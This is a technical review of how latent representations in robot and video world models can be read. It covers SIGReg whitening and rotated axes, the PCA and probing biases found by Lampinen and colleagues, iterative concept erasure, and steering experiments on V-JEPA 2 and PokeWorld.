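Even approximate whitening makes PCA plots of robot tasks hard to interpret. Ivashkov and colleagues trained 192-dimensional encoders with SIGReg and found that the explained variances had no clear drop and the physical state was spread over many components. Linear probes still recovered the cube's position with an R² of 0.975 and the gripper's with 0.986. Their inverse-model encoders gave much tidier PCA plots, including a clear map of the agent's position on Push-T, but on that task a linear probe predicted the block's orientation much less accurately than with SIGReg.

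Compact latent spaces may still be better for planning. On the cube task, the inverse model succeeded in 84% of trials and the SIGReg version in 59%. Zhao and colleagues also found that their changes to LeWorldModel improved planning most in the environments where those changes lowered the effective rank most. They argue that a Gaussian target for the whole space forces the rank too high.

*Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) keeps the Gaussian target but gives each latent coordinate its own learned variance. An encoder that met this target would again have preferred axes, which would be its latent coordinates sorted by variance, but the target doesn't tie any coordinate to a physical quantity.

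### What the encoder recovers in a Gaussian world

A white latent space can encode the physical state in a very simple layout. Klindt and colleagues proved this for LeJEPA, which trains on pairs of related images, such as two frames of a video. LeJEPA pulls the two latent vectors of each pair together, while SIGReg keeps the overall distribution of latent vectors Gaussian.

Let s be the vector of N true variables, such as positions and angles, and let z be the latent vector, also with N numbers. Klindt and colleagues assume that the true variables are independent, that their distribution is the same in both frames, and that each one changes by a function of its current value plus independent noise. Their main theorem covers a Gaussian world, in which s is a standard Gaussian and changes between frames according to

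s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the frames and η is fresh Gaussian noise. The images can be a very complicated function of s, provided the encoder is flexible enough to undo it. If z is exactly Gaussian and white, the average squared distance between paired latent vectors is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. It reaches this minimum only when

z = Qs

for some rotation Q, possibly combined with a reflection. The best encoder therefore recovers all the true variables, but in rotated axes.

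Because each coordinate of z has a fixed variance, minimising the distance between paired vectors is the same as maximising the correlation between each coordinate's values in the two frames. In their proof, Klindt and colleagues write each coordinate as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin s, s² − 1 and s³ − 3s and are uncorrelated when s is a standard Gaussian. With several variables, the sum also includes products of these polynomials.

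Noise between the frames weakens the higher degrees more. For degree two, the average of s′² − 1 for a given s is

ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1)

and in general degree k shrinks by a factor of ρᵏ. If a coordinate has a share w₁ of its variance in degree one, w₂ in degree two and so on, its correlation between frames is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so this sum is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only when w₁ = 1. Every coordinate of the best encoder must therefore be a linear function of s. A linear map that turns one white Gaussian into another must be a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard lemmas as given.

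The penalty for a small amount of curvature is slight. With ρ = 0.95, moving 10% of a coordinate's variance into degree two lowers its correlation from 0.950 to 0.945. Another theorem bounds the damage when training stops short of the optimum:

E‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is the excess distance between paired vectors, and ε measures how far the covariance matrix is from the identity. For two true variables with ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.15, or 7% of the total variance. With ρ = 0.99 it rises to 0.87, or 44%. Consecutive video frames are often nearly identical, so even a small excess loss can leave the bound too loose to be useful.

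### When the world is not Gaussian

Conversely, Klindt and colleagues proved that among worlds that meet their three assumptions, only Gaussian ones guarantee that every optimal white encoder is linear. In general, the best coordinate is the function of a true variable that changes most slowly. This function is linear only if the slope of the log density is also linear, which makes the density Gaussian.

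Losing the guarantee sometimes does little harm. For a robot that moves randomly between walls at 0 and L, the function of its position x that changes most slowly is cos(πx/L). Its correlation with x is −0.993, so a linear probe for x would still reach an R² of 0.986.

Differences in speed can do more damage. If a slow variable has a correlation of 0.99 between frames, its degree-two polynomial has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, still higher than a faster variable's 0.95. An encoder with two outputs can then achieve a lower distance by storing the slow variable twice, once as is and once squared, and dropping the fast one. Klindt and colleagues observed this in experiments. To avoid this in a Gaussian world, the fastest variable must lose its correlation less than twice as quickly as the slowest, which is hard to satisfy in a scene with a quick gripper and a heavy block.

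### Tests with known variables and a robot arm

To test the main theorem, Klindt and colleagues generated Gaussian variables and scrambled them with a nonlinear network. A linear probe predicted the original variables from the scrambled data with an R² of 0.72 to 0.78. When the probe used the latent vectors of an encoder trained with SIGReg, R² exceeded 0.999 for every size from 2 to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables, it was 0.66 at a batch size of 256 and 0.999 at a batch size of 1,024. The encoder had the same type of architecture as the scrambling network, so these results concern training more than the encoder's flexibility. A general-purpose MLP encoder still reached 0.987 with eight variables.

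Real encoders usually have more outputs than the scene has physical variables. In the eight-variable test, an encoder with 16 outputs left the extra dimensions almost empty, so the explained variances would drop sharply after the eighth component. In another test with two variables, the encoder filled some of the extra dimensions with nonlinear functions of those variables. A long, flat PCA spectrum can therefore come from a scene with very few physical variables.

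Their test from pixels used Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian world with ρ = 0.99, an encoder with two outputs recovered the angles with a linear R² of 0.95. The scores fell when they trained instead on pairs of frames recorded from a trained policy.

| Frames between the paired images | Latent vector predicted from both angles | Shoulder predicted from latent vector | Wrist predicted from latent vector |
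|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise that R² never exceeds 0.5 on this data, but that figure comes from predicting the latent vector from the joint angles. Predicting the angles from the latent vector, as probes usually do, gave an R² of about 0.8 for both joints.

They attribute the drop partly to the non-Gaussian angles, but the experiment changes several things at once. The two joints move at different speeds, and 13.6% of the shoulder angles lie beyond ±180°, where an angle looks the same in an image as that angle plus a full turn. The test images also showed Gaussian poses in both conditions, which favours the encoder trained on such poses.

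Two outputs are also too few to encode two joints that turn freely, because each joint angle needs a sine and a cosine. Ivashkov and colleagues trained a 192-dimensional SIGReg encoder on recordings from the same kind of policy, and a linear probe predicted the sines and cosines of the joint angles with an R² of 0.999. Non-Gaussian data therefore doesn't prevent a linear readout when the encoder has enough dimensions, even though the theorem no longer guarantees one.

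### What a rotation does to correlations

Suppose an encoder stores two independent variables, s₁ and s₂, each with a variance of 1, but rotates them by 45°:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Each variable then has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each coordinate, so GTC, which keeps only the largest correlation for each variable, is 0.71 for both. Linear regression still recovers both variables exactly, since s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A second training run might end with no rotation and a GTC of 1, even though both encoders hold the same information in equally simple layouts.

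The effect grows with the number of dimensions. If a linear probe reads a variable perfectly, then after a random rotation in 192 dimensions, the variable's correlations with the coordinates are the entries of a random unit vector. Their squares sum to 1, so a typical correlation has magnitude 0.07, and the largest of the 192 is usually about 0.21. GTC would therefore be about 0.2, which is lower than the 0.3 that chance alone could produce for the target in the earlier robot tasks.

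In a whitened latent space, the squared correlations between a physical quantity and all the coordinates add up to the R² of a linear probe for that quantity. Researchers who already have a full correlation table can use this sum as a quick correction to GTC. With d coordinates and n independent images, chance adds about d/n to the sum, or 0.1 for 192 coordinates and 2,000 images, so a probe score on held-out data is still better.

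Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so it does not affect KNN-MSE, t-SNE or a planner that uses straight-line distance to a goal. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning with any cost function of this kind gives the same actions in the rotated space as in the true one, provided the model's predictions are correct. The arbitrary axes are a problem for someone who reads a PCA plot or adjusts one coordinate at a time.

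### Recovering individual variables

Rotating a white Gaussian doesn't change its distribution, so no statistic of the latent vectors alone can reveal the rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the observations instead. It defines a variable's footprint as the set of observed values, such as pixels or sensor readings, that the variable can change.

For example, s₁ might affect sensors 1 and 2 while s₂ affects only sensor 3, giving three dependencies. After a 45° rotation, each latent coordinate affects all three sensors, giving six dependencies. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. In practice, it estimates how the observations change with the latent vector by fitting small regressions among neighbouring points, then minimises the sum of the absolute slopes.

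Zheng and colleagues proved that the exact version recovers every variable, up to its sign and the order of the coordinates, if the encoder has already recovered the variables up to a rotation, no two footprints are identical, and the effects of different variables on an observation do not cancel out. Footprints can overlap or contain one another, so the proof allows a lamp that brightens every pixel alongside an object that affects only some of them.

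DSReg scored within 0.001 of a rotation fitted to the true values in a test with eight true variables and encoders trained from pixels. The score is the average absolute correlation when each variable is paired with a different coordinate. PCA and two other methods that use only the latent vectors, Varimax and FastICA, left the variables mixed. When two variables had identical footprints, DSReg found the plane that contained them but could not separate them.

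This failure matters for pose because an object's x- and y-positions can generally change the same pixels in a raw image, which are all the pixels the object can ever cover. Separating the two positions would require different observations, such as from sensors that respond to only one direction of movement. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

Actions can provide the missing information. Liu, Huang and Shi (*I Act Therefore I Am*, 2026) study models that predict the next latent vector from the current one and the action. They prove that a suitable training objective recovers each true variable in its own coordinate, up to order and a one-dimensional invertible transformation. The proof requires that the images determine the true state and that, for d variables, at least 2d + 1 actions change the transitions in sufficiently different ways, which means at least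 nine actions for four variables.

Besides enough actions, the proof for the Gaussian version of their model requires that actions change both the average next value of a variable and the amount of noise around it. A robot whose motor noise is the same for every action doesn't meet this condition, however many directions it can move in. Neither does a scene with a target that the robot can't affect, because the target behaves the same way after every action.

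If the conditions hold, a single-coordinate score such as GTC becomes meaningful again. The coordinate may still be a curved function of the physical variable, so Spearman's rank correlation is a better choice than Pearson's, because Spearman's is 1 or −1 for any smooth invertible curve.

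## Quantities that the first principal components miss

Unless a latent space is white, meaning that every direction has equal variance, PCA usually finds a few directions with clearly more variance than the rest. One quantity can account for most of the variance even when the network depends just as heavily on another, so these directions don't necessarily encode the quantities that matter most to the network.

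### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs to compute two features at once from a list of binary inputs, with a separate output for each feature. The easy feature copied an input value. The hard feature was the sum of four other inputs modulo 2, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Flipping any one of the four reverses the answer, so a linear model of the inputs does no better than chance. The remaining inputs were noise. By the end of training, the networks computed both features correctly on every test input.

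They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. This reverses the usual probe, because the regression predicts the latent vector from the feature:

R² = 1 − Σ‖Wf − φ‖² / Σ‖φ‖²

where f is the feature's value, φ is the latent vector with its mean subtracted, and W holds the fitted weights. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, summarise the result. An ordinary linear probe could read both features perfectly, because the network's own output layer is a linear readout and makes no mistakes.

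The output layer can compensate for the difference in variance with larger weights. If a feature is on half the time and switching it on moves the latent vector by a distance d, it contributes d²/4 to the variance. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the easy feature moves the latent vector √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far as the hard one. An output weight 3.2 times as large for the hard feature gives both features the same effect on the outputs.

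Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both features by intervening on its latent vectors. For each feature, they took the difference between the latent vectors predicted for "feature on" and "feature off", and added multiples of it to the latent vectors of test inputs. Moving along the hard feature's difference vector flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input, and did not change its answer for the easy feature unless the move was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller move than for the easy one, which is consistent with the hard feature's smaller variance.

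### Learning order, prevalence and exceptions

The network learned the easy feature almost at once. A linear probe could already read it from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still had more.

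Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. It may represent various intermediate combinations of the four inputs, and a regression on the final answer alone misses the variance from those combinations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also regressed the latent vector on all 16 patterns of the four inputs, which captures any function of them. This closed the gap only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

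In another experiment, some features were on in 50% of the examples and others in 10%. The network computed all of them perfectly, but the rare ones explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rare features receive fewer training updates and so are learned later. Some of the difference would appear even if both kinds of feature moved the latent vector equally far, though. A feature that is on in a share p of the examples and moves the latent vector a distance d contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. That is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, or 36% as much. For a robot that touches an object in 1% of its frames, contact would contribute 4% as much as a feature that is on in half of them.

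These patterns have exceptions, so researchers can't simply correct for them. With the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature eventually took up slightly more variance than the easy one. In residual image networks, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. When the images contained other objects, colour took up more variance than shape.

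Distance to a target is a nonlinear function of two positions, so by analogy we might expect it to explain less of the representation's variance than either position does. The experiments don't test this directly. Their networks had an output for every feature, whereas an encoder trained to reconstruct images or predict latent vectors may never need to compute the distance.

### Effects on PCA, regression and similarity analysis

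In a plot of the first two principal components, the latent vectors formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, but the hard feature was not visible. It appeared in the third component. When the network also had to compute two, three or four easy features, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth component, respectively. A robot's encoder may hold many more quantities, so a two-dimensional plot could easily omit one that the policy needs.

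Lampinen and colleagues also ran the rest of the network on only the top components. Two components were enough for perfect answers on the easy feature, but answers on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. The same test is useful for a robot policy, because if the policy fails when it receives only the two plotted components, the plot omits something the policy uses.

t-SNE did better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. Among inputs with the same easy value, the hard feature was the next clear difference, and it split the clusters. With four easy features, the hard one was difficult to see in the t-SNE plot too.

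*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most baselines in recent benchmarks for detecting and steering concepts. It also notes that principal components must be orthogonal, while the features a network learns may be correlated.

Regression has the same bias when it predicts the latent vector. In the two-feature network, the easy feature alone explains about 50% of the variance, and adding the hard one raises this to about 55%. The hard feature therefore seems minor, although it is half of what the network computes. Neuroscientists often judge models of the brain by how much neural activity they explain, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that these scores may mostly reflect the simplest features.

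Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by calculating the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system and correlating the two lists. Suppose a network computes both features, and a difference in the easy feature adds 10 to the squared distance between two latent vectors while a difference in the hard feature adds 1. The possible squared distances are then 0, 1, 10 and 11, and they are equally common if both features are balanced and independent. A second network that computes only the easy feature has squared distances of 0, 0, 10 and 10 for the same pairs, and their correlation with the first network's distances is 0.995. For a network that computes only the hard feature, the correlation is 0.10. RSA would therefore make it look as if the first network hardly computes the hard feature.

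Real networks behaved similarly. Those trained on both features looked very much like those trained only on the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another, since each could compute that feature in a different way.

Variance can still affect which features a new model relies on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen latent vectors to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A new policy trained on a frozen encoder might likewise rely mainly on whichever useful quantity has the most variance.

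### Homomorphic encryption

A quantity can have a large influence on a computation even if no practical probe can read it. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

One of the schemes they cite works on whole numbers and uses a secret odd number p as its key. To encrypt a bit m (0 or 1), the user picks random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and calculates

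c = m + 2r + pq

Dividing c by p leaves the remainder m + 2r, which is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0. With p = 101, for example, 1 + 4 + 707 = 712 and 1 + 6 + 404 = 411 both encrypt the bit 1. Their sum, 1,123, leaves the remainder 12, which is even and so decrypts to 0, the sum of the two bits modulo 2. Their product, 292,632, leaves the remainder 35, which is odd and so decrypts to 1, the product of the bits. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any logical circuit, as long as the remainders stay below p. Real systems use far larger numbers and take extra steps to keep the remainders small.

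A computer could therefore calculate Lampinen's hard feature by adding four encrypted inputs. The bits would still determine the result, but PCA on the encrypted values would mostly show the random number q, and a probe trained without the key should do no better than chance.

This proves that a computation can use a quantity that a probe fails to find. But it is a weak reason to expect trained robots to work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for making information hard to read. The network's later layers also have to use the latent vector. If the next layer is linear, any answer it produces must be linearly readable from that vector, as the hard feature was in these experiments.

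The guarantee is weaker when the encoder's latent vector goes to a deep policy or predictor, which can decode quantities that are encoded nonlinearly. The block's angle in LeWorldModel is a mild example, since an MLP probe predicted it much better than a linear probe did. Nonlinear encoding and low variance are more realistic concerns than anything like encryption.

### BeJEPA: subtracting posture to reveal position

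Researchers can sometimes remove a dominant source of variance before running PCA if it hides a weaker one. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a humanoid robot in *BeJEPA*. Their world model encodes the robot's posture, position in the world and heading in one latent vector of 256 numbers. A policy receives the current latent vector and that of a goal, and selects actions to move the current vector closer to the goal vector.

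Yan and colleagues combined 80 body states with random headings and random world positions up to 1 m from the origin along each axis. For each body state, they subtracted the mean latent vector over all the world poses. They then ran one PCA on what was left. World x varied mainly along the first component and world y along the second. Headings separated partly along the third but overlapped substantially.

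To see why the subtraction matters, suppose a robot either stands or kneels, one metre to the left or right of the origin, and its latent vector has two coordinates.

| Posture and position | Latent vector | After subtracting posture means | After subtracting position means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, left | 4, −1 | 0, −1 | 4, 0 |
| Standing, right | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Kneeling, left | −4, −1 | 0, −1 | −4, 0 |
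| Kneeling, right | −4, 1 | 0, 1 | −4, 0 |

Posture has a variance of 16 and position has a variance of 1, so the first component of the original vectors is posture, which explains 94% of the variance. Subtracting the posture means, (4, 0) and (−4, 0), leaves only position, which then explains 100%. Subtracting the position means instead leaves only posture. Either quantity can therefore be the first component for the same encoder, so a caption has to state what the researchers subtracted.

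The subtraction leaves the variance of position at 1 but changes its share of the total variance. A plot of the adjusted vectors can't show whether position made up 6% of the original variance or 0.06%, and Yan and colleagues report neither this share nor the variance explained by the three components. The share matters because BeJEPA's reward for reaching a goal falls as the squared latent distance to it grows. LeWorldModel's planner also relies on latent distance.

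The result also depends on combining every posture with many positions. If the robot in the example stood only on the left and knelt only on the right, the posture means would be (4, −1) and (−4, 1), and subtracting them would remove position along with posture. BeJEPA avoids this problem by combining postures and positions at random.

Pooling 80 postures also makes the finding more informative than a clean-looking plot usually is. If each posture had its own latent direction for x, pooling them would blur the pattern. Instead, x stands out in the shared PCA, which is good evidence that moving the robot shifts the latent vector in a similar way whatever its posture. The match between the principal components and the x and y axes is less informative. If x and y had equal weight, the components could have come out at any angle, as in Jonschkowski's square room, so the encoder probably represents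 one of them slightly more strongly.

Different headings overlap along the third component, but this is weak evidence that the model represents heading poorly. The component may follow only the cosine of the heading, which is the same for 60° and −60°. A plot of the third component against the fourth, coloured by heading, might separate such pairs.

The policy's behaviour shows that the latent vector contains heading and that the policy uses it, even though the first three principal components separate heading only partly. The policy receives the goal only as a latent vector, and with fixed goals the robot's average closest approach was 0.16 m for position and 2.5° for heading. Yan and colleagues also placed goals on a circle of radius 1.5 m and varied the requested heading independently of the location. The robot could walk to a goal behind it or to one side and arrive facing the requested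 way.

Linear readouts were less useful for judging control. They recovered position and orientation about as well from BeJEPA as from BFM-Zero, an earlier humanoid model that Yan and colleagues retrained with world positions. But at its closest, BFM-Zero was still an average of 0.45 m from the target position and 8.3° from the target heading.

### Speed and direction at different depths

The networks so far had one latent vector to study, but a deep encoder has one at every layer, and a quantity may be readable at only some layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of two families of video encoders. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the latent vectors of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE V2 learns by reconstructing the hidden pixels.

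One test used 392 short videos of a single ball rolling across a floor in a straight line, seen from above. The videos covered eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. Linear probes could recover speed from the earliest layers, but they could reliably recover direction only from about a third of the way up the network, around layer 8 of 24 in the large V-JEPA 2 model.

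Speed may be available early because a fast ball changes more of the image from frame to frame, whichever way it rolls. Direction appears late, although the early layers contain some information about it. According to Joseph and colleagues, this information is scattered across small patches of the image and tied to particular locations. A probe trained on one half of the frame generalised well to the other half only from about layer 8 onwards. The change at that depth is therefore mostly in how the information is arranged, from local signals to a code that works anywhere in the image.

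The ball's position might also reveal its direction. The balls started within 2 m of the centre along each axis, and the fastest rolled at 7 m/s for 0.67 seconds, covering 4.7 m. If one of these rolled to the right, it ended at least 2.7 m to the right of the centre, so its last frame alone rules out the opposite direction. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) found this kind of shortcut in a different set of clips, where the object's position at the first time step was enough to determine its direction. On those clips, a linear probe on SigLIP, an image encoder, scored 97.4% for direction and 73.5% for speed, compared with 98.8% and 81.2% for V-JEPA. A single-frame baseline would show how much of the direction score in Joseph's videos comes from motion.

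Joseph and colleagues also tested how the network computes direction. Around the critical depth, they blocked attention between nearby patches at nearby times. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is good evidence that the encoder builds its representation of direction by comparing neighbouring patches over time.

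Physical quantities can be easier to find in the middle layers than near the output. Probes for distinguishing physically possible from impossible videos performed near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle third and got worse towards the output. Someone who plotted only the last layer, the usual choice, could wrongly conclude that the encoder never represented the distinction clearly. Averaging over patches can also discard information that a probe on individual patches would find.

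### What a direction ring leaves out

To study the layout of direction, Joseph and colleagues fitted the activity y of each unit inside the network's MLP layers with

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

where θ is the ball's direction. The two weights β₁ and β₂ give each unit a preferred direction and a strength. At layer 8, the preferred directions covered the full circle and the units formed an organised ring, which was absent at layer 0. Each direction came from separate videos, so this ring can't be an effect of sampling one repeated loop, as it might be for the maze agent.

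The ring shows that the units together distinguish all eight directions and that opposite directions lie opposite each other. But it includes only the part of each unit's response that follows a sine wave with one cycle per full turn of direction. A unit that responded equally to leftward and rightward motion, and less to vertical motion, would follow cos 2θ. Its fitted β₁ and β₂ would both be zero, so it would not contribute to the ring even though it carries information about direction.

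Averaging the latent vectors for each of eight directions gives eight points, which can span at most seven dimensions after centring. These dimensions correspond to the sine and cosine of θ, 2θ and 3θ, plus cos 4θ. A two-dimensional ring can therefore omit up to five dimensions of the average response to direction. It also omits how the response to direction changes with speed or position.

Joseph and colleagues reported a much larger number of features for direction. They trained a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of direction, removed the components it used from the latent vectors, and repeated this with new probes until the probes failed. This required removing roughly 40 to 50 features near layer 8 and up to 80 near the output. They concluded that the encoder spreads direction over tens of nearly orthogonal components.

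The components are nearly orthogonal mainly because of the procedure, which removes each probe's directions before training the next. The count itself is also unreliable as a measure of dimension. Suppose two latent coordinates are

z₁ = s + n and z₂ = n

where s is the quantity of interest and n is an unrelated quantity, both with a variance of 1. One probe direction reads s perfectly, because s = z₁ − z₂. Removing that direction leaves z₁ + z₂ = s + 2n, from which a second probe predicts s with an R² of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Joseph and colleagues stopped when R² fell below 0.1, so their method would count two dimensions for a single number.

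If the encoder stored s and n in separate coordinates, the method would count only one dimension, even though a linear transformation turns one encoding into the other. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves a general version of this result for the same kind of procedure. With more latent coordinates, the leftover correlation can allow a longer series of probes.

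*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) showed that removing probe directions one after another is not the best way to erase a quantity. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a quantity is erased exactly when every remaining latent coordinate has zero covariance with it. In the example, only z₁ covaries with s, so deleting z₁ is enough. Probes for direction predict its sine and cosine, whose covariances with the latent vector span at most two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions would stop every linear probe from predicting either one on that data, whereas the repeated procedure removes dozens.

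The long series of probes still shows that direction is encoded redundantly, meaning many different combinations of latent coordinates can partly predict it. But it doesn't show that the encoder needs dozens of dimensions to represent direction.

### Does steering direction take dozens of dimensions?

Joseph and colleagues also changed the latent vectors at layer 8 so that the probes would output a new direction. Changing the vectors along a single probe had little effect, but changing them along all the probes together brought the error relative to the new direction below 0.5°. An error this small is not surprising if they used the same probes to define the change and to measure it.

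A stricter test used a separate probe, trained only on other videos. Before steering, its readings were on average 82.9° from the target direction. Steering along one to five probes left an error of more than 50°, while steering along 20 probes (40 dimensions) reduced it to 11.9°. The separate probe's error on unsteered videos was 4.9°, so steering along 20 probes worked fairly well but not perfectly.

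Joseph and colleagues interpret this as evidence that controlling direction takes coordinated changes in dozens of dimensions. However, there may be a much simpler way to change a linear probe's reading, which is to add a single vector to the latent vector. Let μ(θ) be the average latent vector of all videos with direction θ. A linear probe's average reading over those videos equals its reading of μ(θ), so an accurate probe reads μ(θ) as θ. Adding μ(90°) − μ(θ) to a video's latent vector therefore changes the probe's reading from θ to 90°. Each change of direction has its own vector, which should work for any accurate linear probe.

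Lampinen and colleagues used the same kind of difference vector to flip their networks' answers. In the video encoder, the averages would come from only about 30 training videos per direction, so they would be somewhat noisy. Joseph and colleagues found that changing only the plane of the ring failed to steer direction, but that ring came from units inside the MLP layers, not from the full latent vector. Steering with the averages would be a simple way to check whether dozens of dimensions are necessary.

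The follow-up *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) shows why the choice of readout matters. Alam trained a probe on a smaller VideoMAE model to distinguish possible from impossible videos. The probe's accuracy peaked at 70%. Adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector at layer 5 then drove its estimated probability of "impossible" to 1 or 0, depending on the sign of the multiple.

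This outcome follows arithmetically if the probe calculates w · z + b, because adding αw/‖w‖ to z raises its score by α‖w‖, whatever the network does with the information. Alam also found that adding the vector at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concluded that the relevant information is localised around layer 5 and earlier. But the probe read layer 5, so changes to later layers couldn't affect its score. The results from adding the vector at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because those changes had to pass through part of the network before reaching the probe.

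Neither study tested whether steering changes what the model predicts. V-JEPA 2 has a predictor that forecasts the latent vectors of later frames, so researchers could change the ball's encoded direction at layer 8, run the remaining layers and the predictor, and read the ball's position from the predicted vectors. If the predictor uses the encoded direction, the predicted ball should move in the new direction at its original speed.

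## Hidden mass, drag and stiffness: what is readable and what the model uses

The video-encoder studies changed a ball's encoded direction without checking whether the model's forecasts also changed. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures both what a linear probe can read from a world model and how the model's forecasts depend on the same quantity. It introduces PokeWorld, a simulated environment where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. No single image reveals these quantities, so a model has to infer them from how the scene changes.

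### How each quantity affects the motion

The object's velocity v follows

m dv/dt = F − γmv + F_wall, where F = k d^(3/2)

Here m is the mass, γ the drag, k the stiffness and d how far the finger presses into the object. When nothing touches the object, the mass cancels out and the speed falls as e^(−γt). Drag ranges from 0.5 to 4 per second, so a gliding object loses between 33% and 96% of its speed over 16 time steps (0.8 seconds). Mass matters on contact, because the same push changes a heavy object's velocity less.

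Stiffness hardly affects the object's path, because in a collision without damping the final speeds depend only on the masses and the starting speeds. Compressing the contact to depth d takes energy (2/5)k d^(5/2), so for a given collision energy the greatest depth is proportional to k^(−2/5) and the peak force to k^(2/5). Across PokeWorld's range of stiffness, from 500 to 6,000, the peak force, which a touch sensor records directly, rises by a factor of 2.7. The contact time falls by the same factor, so the object leaves at the same speed.

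### Recovery, readout and the slope ratio

A low probe score may just mean that the sensors never captured the quantity. To check this, Tan and colleagues trained a GRU to predict each parameter from 16 steps of raw observations and actions. They call its R² on new episodes the recovery. These are the scores for windows that include contact:

| Observations | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
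| Object's path, taken from the images | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| The same, with finger state and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| True object state, with finger state and touch | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

When the object only glided, its path in the images was enough to recover drag with an R² of 0.99. On contact windows, the GRU reached 0.41, but this is not an upper limit, because a world model trained directly on the true parameters gave a linear readout of 0.46.

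The second measurement, the readout, is the held-out R² of a linear probe on the predictor's internal state after 16 steps. If recovery is high and readout is low, the observations contained the quantity but the probe could not read it from that state.

The third measurement, the slope ratio, tests the forecasts:

S = (slope of the forecast against the parameter) / (slope of the true outcome against the parameter)

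Both regressions control for the starting state and the other parameters. In this invented example, three models forecast how many centimetres an object will glide:

| | Drag 1 | Drag 2 | Drag 3 | Slope ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 40 | 30 | 20 | | |
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 67 |
| Model C | 20 | 30 | 40 | −1 | 267 |

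Model B has a smaller error than model A, but its forecasts don't depend on drag. Model A's forecasts vary with drag exactly as the simulator's results do, although they are all too short.

The slope ratio compares episodes with different true parameters, without directly editing the latent vector. It can show that forecasts respond to evidence of drag, but not which part of the latent vector carries that evidence.

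### Touch as an input and touch as a target

Tan and colleagues' world models resemble LeWorldModel and use the same regulariser, SIGReg. Some models also received the finger's state and touch readings as inputs, and some also had to predict them. The table gives the readout on contact windows, averaged over three training runs.

| Inputs | Extra targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
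| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger state, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger state | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger state, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger state, touch | Finger state, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A model that received touch but did not predict it scored −0.01 for stiffness, although the GRU had recovered stiffness from the same sensors with an R² of 0.78. A model that predicted touch without receiving it scored 0.43, well above the GRU's −0.03 from images. This is probably because the GRU received only the object's path, while the full images also show the finger and how far it presses into the object.

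Another test gives clearer evidence that the target caused the difference. Tan and colleagues varied how heavily the touch loss weighted frames with contact. At weights of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness readout was 0.49, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00, while the drag readout hardly changed.

They explain this through the squared-error loss. The forecast that minimizes this loss is the average outcome given the model's state, so encoding a parameter helps only if it shifts that average. Stiffness barely shifts future images but strongly shifts the peak force. The model that only received touch could have kept stiffness in its latent vector, but it also has to predict that vector. Touch is probably hard to predict, so leaving it out would make the prediction task easier.

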